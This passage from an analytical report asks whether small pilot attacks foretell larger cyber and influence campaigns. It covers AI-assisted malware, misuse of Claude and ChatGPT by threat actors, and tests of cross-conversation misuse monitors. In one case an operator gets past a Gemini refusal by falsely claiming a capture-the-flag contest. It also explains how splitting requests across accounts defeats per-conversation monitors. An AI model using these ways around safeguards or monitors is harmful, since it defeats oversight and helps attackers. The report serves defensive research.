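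The developer had written PROMPTFLUX's self-update function but had commented it out, so it did not run. The program also limited how often it could call Gemini and saved Gemini's answers in a log file. A log helps a developer check results, but on a victim's computer it would mostly be evidence for investigators. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was in development or testing and could not yet compromise a device or network, and it disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware.

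Google found HONESTCUE three months later, in September 2025. This program uses Gemini to write code that downloads and runs a second piece of malware. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) judged it a probable proof of concept by one person or a small group, mainly because there were many samples, each slightly different from the last. A single VirusTotal user had submitted them, possibly to see which ones antivirus products would catch. The developer was also using the chat service Discord to test delivery.

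HONESTCUE's built-in requests to Gemini included one for a program that only prints a greeting. Like the test code at SolarWinds, this request has hardly any purpose other than testing. The SolarWinds code reached real customers, but Google describes no victims of HONESTCUE, so the malware was in development and had not reached the pilot stage.

Neither program seems to have spread since. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists both again but describes no new use of either. It also appears to swap their descriptions, so its mention of them adds little. Splunk's undated guide to detecting PROMPTFLUX, *Analytics Story*, also calls the program a proof of concept.

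Google called PROMPTFLUX's technique an "early and significant indicator" of how criminals would use AI. That forecast may still prove right, but the technique was not yet typical a year later. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found that most AI-enabled attacks it could document in the first half of 2026 still used AI to improve existing methods. An unusual sample can show that a technique is possible without showing that attackers will choose to use it on a large scale.

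Attackers can also use malware while they are still developing it. In June 2025, the month it identified PROMPTFLUX, Google found that the Russian state-backed group APT28 was using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware used a language model to generate commands for collecting documents from the victim's computer. Newer samples hid the code better and changed how the malware contacted the attackers. A defender who saw only these slightly different samples might have mistaken PROMPTSTEAL for another experiment like HONESTCUE.

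### PromptLock came from a university

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. The program used a language model to write scripts that searched a computer's files, copied them out and encrypted them. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

ESET had noted that PromptLock looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, and was roughly right about its stage of development. The mistake was to treat the program as a sign of what criminals were doing. Researchers who want to show that AI ransomware is possible have to write code that does much of what a criminal's code would do. A missing function doesn't show who wrote the program, because a criminal may not have added the function yet and a researcher may have left it out on purpose.

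Better evidence of intent usually comes from outside the program's main code. PROMPTFLUX's developer gave some files names that made them look like ordinary installers, which would help trick victims but would be unnecessary in a laboratory demonstration. Records of victims, payments or the servers behind a program would be even stronger evidence.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed both PromptLock and PROMPTFLUX as "experimental" in a table of new malware. The label was accurate for both, but PromptLock was a university project. Including it when calculating how often experimental malware leads to a criminal campaign would make the rate too low.

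A sample can be equally misleading about its author's resources. Check Point Research (2026) reports that analysts first attributed VoidLink, a well-built malware framework, to a coordinated team, but a single developer had built it with a commercial AI programming tool. The analysts learned this from the developer's security lapse, because nothing in the malware revealed it. If one person can produce such work quickly, polished code is no longer good evidence of a long development phase or a large organisation.

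The purpose operators give a model is also unreliable. An operator with links to China asked Gemini how to exploit a system the operator had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The operator then claimed to be taking part in a "capture-the-flag" contest, a legal hacking competition, and Gemini helped. Google found that the operator then used the same excuse for many other requests, including some about phishing. This is a clear example of someone using a tactic more widely after it worked, but the operator was probing Gemini's safeguards rather than running a pilot on victims.

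### An exploit planned for mass use

The May 2026 edition of the tracker describes a criminal plan that Google Threat Intelligence Group discovered before it saw any large attack. Several prominent criminals were planning together to attack many targets at once. They had a zero-day exploit for a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web browser. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password.

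Google has high confidence that an AI model helped the group find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. The code contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google recognised AI's involvement from this code, whereas OpenAI recognised it in ScopeCreep from conversations with its own model.

Google claims only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, and it repeats the phrase in a second announcement. It also says it worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw and disrupt the activity. By contrast, the February edition states without any "may" that Google cut off a different attack before criminals could use the flaw involved. Google Threat Intelligence Group credits the discovery of that flaw partly to Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws.

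Someone may already have used the exploit in the May case. Google's summary first refers to a criminal "using" it, then says the criminals "planned to use it". The first phrase could mean a live test or could just be loose wording. Google names no victim and gives no date for the planned attack, so readers can't calculate the lead time.

The attack might also have been smaller than the criminals hoped. The exploit required a valid username and password, so the group would have needed stolen passwords for each target. Repairing the flaw was still worthwhile whatever the group intended, because the repair protects anyone who installs it from other attackers.

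On the available evidence, this was preparation rather than a pilot. Still, defenders found the tool before the criminals had used it widely, which shows that defenders can sometimes find a large operation before it starts.

### Thirty companies in four days

A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 came closer to the usual picture of a trial followed by a campaign. The criminal had broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data from one of them. The criminal then turned to the AI industry and tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its passwords and keys. These included keys to several AI companies' models, which the criminal used to continue the attacks at the vendor's expense.

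A follow-on campaign from the same servers attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic writes that GTG-50020 had found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes against all thirty. This meets most of the definition of a pilot, because the operator learned from a live success and then used the method widely. But the first attack was also valuable in itself, and Anthropic reports no sign that the operator planned it as a test.

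If the thirty attacks were evenly spread, GTG-50020 reached a new company about every three hours. If the first of the thirty had noticed the attack after a day and immediately warned the rest, seven or eight companies would already have faced the same attack, but more than twenty could still have prepared. A warning from the original victim might have helped all thirty, but Anthropic doesn't say how long before the campaign that first success came, so the lead time is unknown.

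Anthropic also does not say how many of the thirty attacks succeeded. The number of targets grew rapidly, but the criminal failed in every attempt to get access to a Claude model before its release, which was the stated goal.

Other breaches in the same Anthropic report were even faster, with some taking two to three hours. A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. These times cover only the attack on one victim and exclude any time the intruder had spent practising on others.

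In September 2026, Google reported another fast campaign, in which the criminal group TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours (SecurityWeek, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) puts the number stolen in the thousands. Any test of the finished tool must have happened within those six hours.

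| Case | Interval | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-50020 | About four days | Attacks on about thirty AI companies, after an earlier success |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliate | About three hours | From one stolen token to control of one victim's cloud systems |
| TeamPCP | Less than six hours | From planning to the end of a mass theft |
| Print-server campaign, described earlier | Less than a day | From the first break-in to the full launch |

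Only the print-server figure measures the time between a first small use and a large campaign. The other figures show how little time defenders have once an attack is under way, but an attacker may give signs long before it starts. TeamPCP had been attacking widely used sources of open-source software since March 2026, so defenders had reason to watch the group even if they had no warning of this particular theft.

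An operation can also reach many victims without repeating an attack. In a supply-chain attack like the one on SolarWinds, another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software provider and used it to take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. A defender waiting for the same intruder to attack a second company would have seen only one break-in.

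### Testing out of the victim's sight

Some attackers now use AI to test their tools in private. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its tools. When a product detected a tool, the agents changed the tool until the products no longer detected it, and the group prepared it for use only after that. Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting that links the group to the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard.

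Victims would therefore have seen mostly tools that had already passed the test, and little or nothing of the failed versions. Anthropic doesn't say this directly, but it follows from the order in which the group worked. Anthropic could observe the testing because the group used Claude for it.

Private testing hid the group's preparations, but the victims could still observe other parts of the operation, including the attacks. The group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels, and used that access to direct guests to malware. Microsoft published a report on the hotel WiFi method in July 2026.

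When a security product detected one of the group's tools on a victim's network, the group also used Claude to change the tool and put it back into use. A new detection therefore protected the victim for a while, but the attackers also learned from it what to change. Anthropic warns that attackers could, "at least in theory", now adapt faster than defenders can produce new detections, but it gives no measurements of either side's speed.

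GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, also used AI agents to look for flaws in security products and test exploits on copies of those products in a laboratory. A separate part of the operation tried to break into the same kinds of product at several government organisations. Anthropic doesn't give the dates of the laboratory tests and the attacks, so it's unclear how much warning an AI company could have passed on.

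Private testing doesn't require a large team. In one session, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop a website exploit and build a lab for testing it. The exploit later worked against at least four websites. Google Threat Intelligence Group has also seen attackers combine AI agents with deliberately vulnerable test systems, apparently to make their attacks more reliable before using them. If private testing becomes common, victims will more often first see an operation in its finished form, and AI companies may be the only outsiders able to observe the tests.

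### What separated the riskiest of 832 accounts

The cases so far are ones that companies chose to describe in detail. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, it lists which attack techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue the user had sought Claude's help with. It also gives each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much Claude had contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

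Guru and colleagues add these three parts instead of multiplying them, so a user who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score rather than zero. The scoring can therefore flag an attack before it starts. They stress that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832, or 67 per cent, used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, used it for "lateral movement", which means moving between computers inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. No other technique distinguished high-risk users as clearly. Stealing passwords from a compromised computer and setting up backdoors on web servers were also several times more common among users with the highest scores.

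Some signs that analysts have traditionally relied on were much less useful. The user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. The number of techniques was about equally uninformative, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Whether someone used a chat window, a programming tool or a direct connection to the model also made no difference.

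The link between lateral movement and risk is partly built into the score. Someone moving through a victim's network has already caused harm or is close to it, and harm is one of the three things the score measures. The finding can help a company decide which accounts to investigate first, but it doesn't show that lateral movement predicts a larger operation.

The number of techniques also didn't distinguish the most dangerous user in the study, the Chinese state-backed group that used Claude Code against about thirty organisations in 2025. The group scored 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It differed from them because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one phase of an attack after another with little human help. Building such software might therefore be an early sign of this kind of operation, even if each request looked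 ordinary.

The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Requests for help finding accounts inside a network increased, while requests about phishing fell. Guru and colleagues see this as a move towards more dangerous uses of AI, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The study records which phases of an attack people used Claude for, but not how far each attack had got when Anthropic banned the account. The two can differ a great deal. For example, someone who asked only for help with malware may have been using it on victims for months without mentioning them, while someone who asked about lateral movement may have been practising in a laboratory.

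Early bans can also make users look less dangerous than they would have become. Suppose that Anthropic banned 100 accounts in their first week, and that 20 of the users would have started moving through victims' networks in the second. None of the 20 would appear in the study as using Claude for lateral movement. The low figure of 6.5 per cent could therefore mean that few attackers wanted this help, that Anthropic banned many of them before they asked for it, or both.

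The selection of accounts may have the opposite effect. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques, and an account that Anthropic closed after one or two requests would often have too little. The 832 accounts may therefore overrepresent users whom Anthropic caught late. To measure how early it catches attackers, Anthropic would need to publish the dates of each account's first malicious request, first known contact with a victim, and ban.

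## Early-warning indicators and how well they perform in tests

An early-warning indicator is an observable sign that a larger operation is more likely to follow. Researchers have tested many signs of malicious activity, but they usually ask whether a post, account or request is malicious now, not whether a small operation will grow. According to *Beyond Content* (2026), research on influence operations has concentrated on describing campaigns, finding groups of accounts that act together, and detecting individual accounts. A detector could do all of this well and still not be able to tell a pilot from a failed campaign of the same size.

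### Four kinds of indicator

Indicators differ in how early they appear and in how much an operator gives up by avoiding them. If an indicator is easy to avoid, only careless operators will keep producing it.

| Indicator | When it appears | Innocent activity that looks similar | What the operator loses by avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure: web addresses registered together, shared hosting | Often weeks before any content | A newspaper chain opening local sites, unrelated customers of one hosting company | Bulk prices and easy management |
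| Accounts: similar creation dates, long dormancy | When the accounts open, or when they wake up | A charity's volunteers signing up together, people returning after years away | Months of waiting |
| Content: near-identical text, synchronised posting | After posting begins | Petitions, fan clubs, news agency copy | Volume, and control over the message |
| Use of AI systems: linked accounts, bulk requests, fixed output formats | During planning and production | Marketing agencies, software developers, academics labelling data | Speed, and often quality |

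Operators usually set up infrastructure before they publish. PeaceData's operators, for example, had their domain about a month before they published original articles in English. But clusters of domain registrations are a better sign of preparation than of a pilot, because a pilot may need only one domain.

Malicious accounts tend to be young and short-lived, and new ones replace them during a campaign, according to research summarised in *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network*. Most new accounts are harmless, however, so creation dates help mainly when defenders already know some of the operator's accounts. *TrollMagnifier* describes a system that was trained on the behaviour of 335 known troll accounts on Reddit and flagged 1,248 more suspects. About two-thirds of the suspects showed some sign of manipulation, such as being created on the same day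 as a known troll account or later being suspended by Reddit.

Being created on the same day as a known account is weak evidence by itself. If the known accounts were created on 100 different days over five years, and people joined Reddit at a steady rate, about one in 18 unrelated accounts would share a creation day with one of them. The system also learned from four times as many accounts as were in the entire Chinese network that Meta removed from Facebook in 2022.

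Content indicators appear only once the operator has started posting. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) looks for unusually consistent behaviour within a group of accounts, such as similar actions within a short time. The synchronised articles on the French agency's fake news sites are an example. Copying is still common even though language models make it unnecessary. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found unsophisticated campaigns that relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting.

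Coordination doesn't show a political purpose, though. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) analyses 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, which made 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026, and describes their activity as crude and commercial. A defender who treated every small cluster of such accounts as a possible political pilot would probably spend most of their time on spam.

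Researchers can also see coordination where there is none if they don't compare suspicious accounts with ordinary ones. Earlier work had suggested that states were coordinating their influence operations with each other on Twitter. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) used better indicators and added a control group of ordinary users, and found no evidence of such coordination.

Hiding can limit an operation's reach. Tech Policy Press' *Old Meets New in Online Influence* gives two examples from Meta's takedowns. An Indian network showed its posts only to people who had accepted its friend requests, and an Iranian network linked to websites that opened only in the Tor browser, which most readers don't have. Pilot operators may not mind such limits, because a small audience is enough for a test.

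Bulk requests to an AI model are also ambiguous, because a political scientist studying public opinion might send almost the same uniform batches of posts as the operator of the S2T surveillance platform. The company can tell from the format that someone is processing a lot of material, but it needs other evidence to learn why.

### Promoted hashtags on Twitter

Detectors can lose a lot of accuracy by acting early. *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) tried to distinguish hashtags that advertisers had paid Twitter to promote from those that had become popular without payment. Twitter labelled the paid ones, so the researchers knew which were which. They collected 75 promoted and 852 organic hashtags that trended in the United States in early 2013. For each, they took the tweets from two days before it trended to two days after, drawn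 from a random tenth of all public tweets.

The researchers calculated 487 features of these tweets, such as the posting accounts' follower counts, the time between tweets and the emotional tone, and tracked how each feature changed over time. For each of the most useful features, their best method found the five known hashtags whose history was most similar to the new hashtag's, and counted how many of the five were promoted. It then averaged these counts into a score.

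The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random promoted hashtag a higher score than a random organic one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The detector reached about 75 per cent at the moment a hashtag began to trend, and over 95 per cent later. It classified hashtags best almost seven hours after they began to trend. Features of the people posting were most useful early on, while timing and the pattern of who retweeted whom mattered more once many people had joined in.

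Even the early test used far more data than a pilot would produce. The promoted hashtags averaged 2,385 tweets each in the sample, about 15 per cent of them posted before the hashtag trended. That is roughly 360 tweets in the sample, which corresponds to about 3,600 on Twitter as a whole. A 50-post pilot would have contributed about five tweets to the sample.

The study included only hashtags that became popular, so it didn't test the detector on campaigns that failed. Its results therefore can't show whether the detector can predict which small campaigns will grow.

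The detector's mistakes show that promoted and organic activity can be hard to separate even in principle. It flagged #madmen, the hashtag of a television series, as promoted. Twitter had not labelled it that way, but it had been promoted on television and radio. The detector missed #sxsw, the hashtag of a large festival in Texas, perhaps because many people were using it before anyone paid to promote it. An influence operation that joins an existing argument, as the Chinese operators did with data centres, would be hard to detect for the same reason.

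### Recognising a campaign from last month's posts

In 2020, Meysam Alizadeh and three colleagues tested whether a program could recognise influence operations from the content of posts alone. Their paper, *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations*, covers Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan activity on Twitter and Russian activity on Reddit, all aimed at the United States. The data included 7.2 million posts from 8,000 troll accounts between late 2015 and 2019, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Tracking Misinformation Campaigns in Real-Time Is Possible, Study Shows* (2020). The researchers compared these posts with posts by average users and politically engaged users.

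The program examined the timing and length of posts that contained a link, whether the link led to a news site, and how each post related to what others were sharing at the time. For example, ordinary users who shared a local news story might mention the mayor, while a Russian troll might mention Hillary Clinton. The researchers ran 463 month-by-month tests. In one kind of test, the program learned from a campaign's known posts in one month and looked for the campaign's posts in the next.

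Wells reports in *Tracking disinformation using "digital fingerprints"* that a program was almost perfectly accurate for the Venezuelan campaign, about 90 per cent accurate for the Chinese and 85 per cent for the Russian. It could also find accounts that were new to an ongoing campaign. It could follow a campaign into the next month fairly easily, but its performance worsened the further ahead the researchers looked.

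Alizadeh, Buntain and colleagues, in *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, explain why this worked. To have influence, an operation must either say something new or say a lot of what people are already saying. Saying a lot takes many low-skilled workers, and their training and performance targets make their posts alike. A pilot of a few dozen posts doesn't need such a workforce, so it may lack the consistency the program relied on.

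The method also works only if somebody has already identified recent posts from a campaign, so it couldn't recognise an unknown operator's first pilot. It would have a better chance with a known operator, but Alizadeh and colleagues found no stable set of features and no single model that worked for every campaign. Operators run pilots to try new tactics, which a program trained on last month's posts is most likely to miss.

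Cody Buntain, one of the researchers, suggested that platforms could use such a program to secretly isolate suspicious accounts instead of deleting them, so the operators would think they were still reaching people. This would spoil a pilot, because the operator would be measuring the response of an audience that never saw the posts. But it would also silence ordinary users flagged by mistake, who couldn't appeal without knowing what had happened.

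### Posts written by models and accounts run by agents

The posts in the Varol and Alizadeh studies date from before operators had capable language models. More recent tests suggest that detecting AI-written text is not a reliable substitute. For *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 social media posts on 11 controversial topics, using both standard models and models they had fine-tuned. Detectors could recognise the posts if the detectors' developers knew the models and had access to them. Performance dropped sharply in the more realistic case, where an attacker doesn't release the model.

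These tests examine single posts, so they don't require a campaign to reach a minimum size. But even a perfect detector would show only that a model had written a post, not whether the post belonged to a pilot campaign or was a complaint about parking that someone had asked a chatbot to polish.

In one experiment, bot detectors trained on older data also lost accuracy against a simulated network of accounts run by a language model. *TeleTwin* (2026), which presents a simulation of Telegram for testing detectors, cites this result.

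Counting posts may also become less useful, because an operation can use AI to improve without posting more. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* examined pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, using models the company built to identify them. It reports that operators used AI to add images and to translate posts for new audiences.

AI agents may still leave simple traces. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) used four signals to look for "puppets" (coordinated inauthentic accounts) among 174,458 AI agents on a platform where agents post. The table lists the signals and adds whether a hypothetical pilot of ten accounts with five posts each could trigger them.

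| Signal | Agents flagged | Could the small pilot set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 847 posts in three months | 410 | No |
| At least three posts in a row, less than a second apart | 98,504 | Yes |
| Nearly identical posts | 80,960 | Yes |
| More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 | No |

The two signals that could catch the pilot flagged 56 and 46 per cent of all agents, so they would hardly narrow the search. The signals that flagged few agents need more accounts or more posts than the pilot has. In a manual check of 200 flagged agents, 94 per cent were puppets. At that rate, about 6,900 of the 115,232 agents flagged by any signal were false alarms. The check doesn't show how many puppets the signals missed, or which puppets belonged to an operation that later grew.

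Newer detectors can also score well on ordinary social media. Ding and Han (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media*, report an F1 of 87.3 per cent for detecting coordinated attacks, 15.2 per cent better than the strongest earlier method. But because of the base-rate problem, the F1 would be lower on a platform where coordinated accounts are rarer than in the test. A single score also doesn't show whether the method works as well for five accounts as for five thousand.

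### One conversation at a time

AI companies have a similar problem when they check each conversation separately. Suppose an operator asks a chatbot to invent a local journalist in one conversation, translate an article in another and draw up a posting schedule in a third. These requests could have come from a novelist, a translator and a shop owner. Only the combination is suspicious, and checking one conversation at a time cannot detect it. Dividing the requests among several accounts also hides the combination.

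Such checks can be accurate when the harm is visible in a single conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The program updates a harm score with every word or part of a word. The researchers, at the AI developer Reflection AI, trained it on more than a million labelled passages from sessions with AI agents.

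When set to flag at most 5 per cent of a set of difficult but harmless sessions, the detection program caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in new sessions, compared with 72.7 per cent for a language model that read the text. A single harmful passage is enough to trigger the program, so it could catch an attacker at the pilot stage, but it would not show how many targets the attacker had in mind.

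### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

The idea of analysing conversations together goes back to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a system that finds patterns in millions of conversations without staff having to read them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's results, describes how it works. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions, removes small groups and summarises the rest. Another model then checks the summaries for personal information.

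Clio was designed to give an overview, but a live monitor has to judge each new request quickly. Two 2026 papers evaluate monitors that connect evidence from different conversations.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks individual users across conversations. Experts first divide a type of attack into its components. A phishing attack, for instance, might need a fake login page and an email that leads people to it. A model identifies which components the user obtained in each conversation, and the system adds them to a running list. The system flags the user once the list covers enough of an attack.

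Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios, some of which came from real ChatGPT conversations. They compared it with a monitor that judged each conversation separately and with one that judged the 20 most suspicious messages in a user's history. Magnet's precision in the table is calculated from its recall and its published F1 of 84 per cent.

| Monitor | Recall: share of attacks caught | Precision: share of alarms that were correct |
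|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% |

If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the harmless ones, and the separate checks about 2 per cent. Most of the improvement came from looking at more than one conversation, since the simpler method with 20 messages did almost as well as Magnet.

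Magnet is designed to ignore repetition, so someone who asks for one phishing email and someone who asks for ten thousand end up with the same list. The system can therefore catch a pilot as early as a full campaign, but it can't distinguish the two. It detects only attacks that experts have described in advance, and Isak and Dressman studied just two types, phishing and an improvised incendiary weapon. Influence operations would be harder to describe this way because ordinary marketing has many of the same components.

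*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for attacks spread over many accounts. It gives every request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a request looks suspicious enough, or its group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to an attack. The monitor added negligible delay for about 99 per cent of traffic.

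The monitor was tested on 50 cybersecurity exercises, which AI agents carried out in small parts. The agents' conversations were mixed with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones. The table compares this monitor with one that checks each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
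| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Separate conversations, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Brown and colleagues counted an attack as detected if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so the table doesn't show how many attacks the monitor stopped. They report that it caught attacks about 30 per cent earlier than the separate checks did.

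There are still many false alarms. With 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.47 per cent means about 400 wrongful refusals, and 4.30 per cent means about 1,170. On a real service, harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large.

The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. It should therefore work best against large campaigns, while a pilot with only a few requests would give it little related activity to use. No attack in the test was followed by a larger campaign, so the results can't show whether the monitor would distinguish a pilot from any other small attack.

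### The cost to privacy

Clio's privacy protection makes pilots harder to find because it removes groups with few conversations or few users. *CLIOPATRA* gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example, and that limit could remove a pilot that used 20. Anthropic could lower the limit to five, but a summary of five conversations is much more likely to reveal something about one of the people in them.

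Monitoring across accounts is more intrusive because the company has to connect people's activity. Isak and Dressman suggest studying whether payment details, devices or internet addresses could link an attacker's accounts. The same details would link family members, or students who share a university network, so one person's requests could make the others look suspicious. The linked records would also be valuable to a thief, or to a government looking for a dissident.

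Monitoring across accounts has shown a real but modest benefit in tests so far. Brown and colleagues compared two monitors at a false-alarm rate of 1.47 per cent. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them with either monitor, but the one that works across accounts would detect about 11 more attacks in every hundred. To use it, the company would have to compare each user's requests with those of other users, which is easier to justify for detecting break-ins at hospitals than for detecting propaganda that nobody reads.

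Public posts are less sensitive. Alizadeh and colleagues used only public activity, and Alizadeh told Wells that he would like a public dashboard showing which popular news stories had an influence operation behind them. It could warn readers without naming any user, but a pilot would rarely make a story popular enough to appear on it.

How long a company keeps its records may matter as much as how many people it monitors. Almost two years passed between Clop's first known test of its MOVEit exploit and the mass thefts. An AI company that deleted conversations after 30 days would protect its users, but it could no longer connect a campaign to a pilot from the year before. To make that connection, it would have to store everyone else's conversations for just as long, since it can't know in advance which ones will matter.

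## What happened after early exposure

Platforms and AI companies often report that an operation they removed early never reached a large audience. To find out whether removal was the reason, they would have to compare the operations they stopped with similar ones they found at the same stage and left alone.

Suppose that 2 per cent of pilots grow into large campaigns, as on the invented platform described earlier, and that a defender stops 100 pilots. About 98 of them would have stayed small anyway. Even if stopping them had no effect, there would be a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 would grow, so seeing no growth does not by itself show that the defender succeeded. The defender would need about 150 cases with no growth to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

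Researchers can almost never compare exposed operations with similar ones that were left alone. No company would let hostile networks run just to see what happened, and the operations that defenders do leave alone are mostly ones they missed or thought harmless. The best substitute is usually a comparison within a single case, such as between the accounts a platform removed and the ones it didn't.

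### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that allows a rough comparison of this kind. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia.

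The plan had six parts. The user wanted to spread negative comments about Takaichi, and to use fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents to send Japanese politicians complaints about her stance on immigration. Three other parts dealt with the cost of living, her supposed far-right leanings and American tariffs. The last was to post positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped writing. At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The operators probably used Chinese models on their own computers, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*. The status report covered every part of the plan except Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese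 influencers for support and launched several hashtags, one of which meant "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI searched for this hashtag and found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, starting in late October. In November, the same memes appeared with a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel posted the same video three times, first with an English title, then with the original hashtag and finally with the corrected one. By 28 November, no version had more than four views. The tweets typically got no response, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views.

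The new hashtag shows that the operators were revising their material as they went, which is one sign of a pilot. But few people had seen the first version, so the correction probably came from someone with better Japanese rather than from the public's response.

The user also wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. The campaign's tiny reach could therefore be due to ChatGPT's refusal, the removals or the campaign's own weakness.

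The campaign went ahead despite the refusal, which delayed the operators by at most about two weeks. They would have needed some of that time anyway to open accounts, many of which date from late October. The refusal may also have made their work slightly worse, since ChatGPT could have pointed out that the first hashtag was awkward.

The removals probably mattered more, if the user's figure is right, because two hundred accounts could have liked and shared one another's posts, and some real users might then have seen them. An operator's admission of losses is more believable than a boast, although it could also be a convenient excuse for poor results.

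The posts that platforms left up are the nearest thing to a comparison group, and almost nobody viewed them. They may not be typical, because the platforms may have caught the most active accounts first. But another case in the same OpenAI report suggests that the campaign would have struggled even without the removals. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. Their views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, on an account with more than 600,000. Since the tweets came from the same prompt, the number of followers probably explains most of the difference. The accounts in the Takaichi campaign were mostly new and had had little time to gain followers.

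The campaign therefore seems most likely to have failed mainly because it was weak. The removals seem to have contributed somewhat, and the refusal little. The people behind it may well do better another time, since the user's reports described more than 100 tactics that similar operations had used against critics of the Chinese government.

### CopyCop after its exposure

CopyCop, a network of fake news websites, grew despite early exposure. It is run by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. On 9 May 2024, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* identified twelve of its sites, which used AI to rewrite real news outlets' articles to add a political slant. The New York Times had reported on some of the sites two months earlier.

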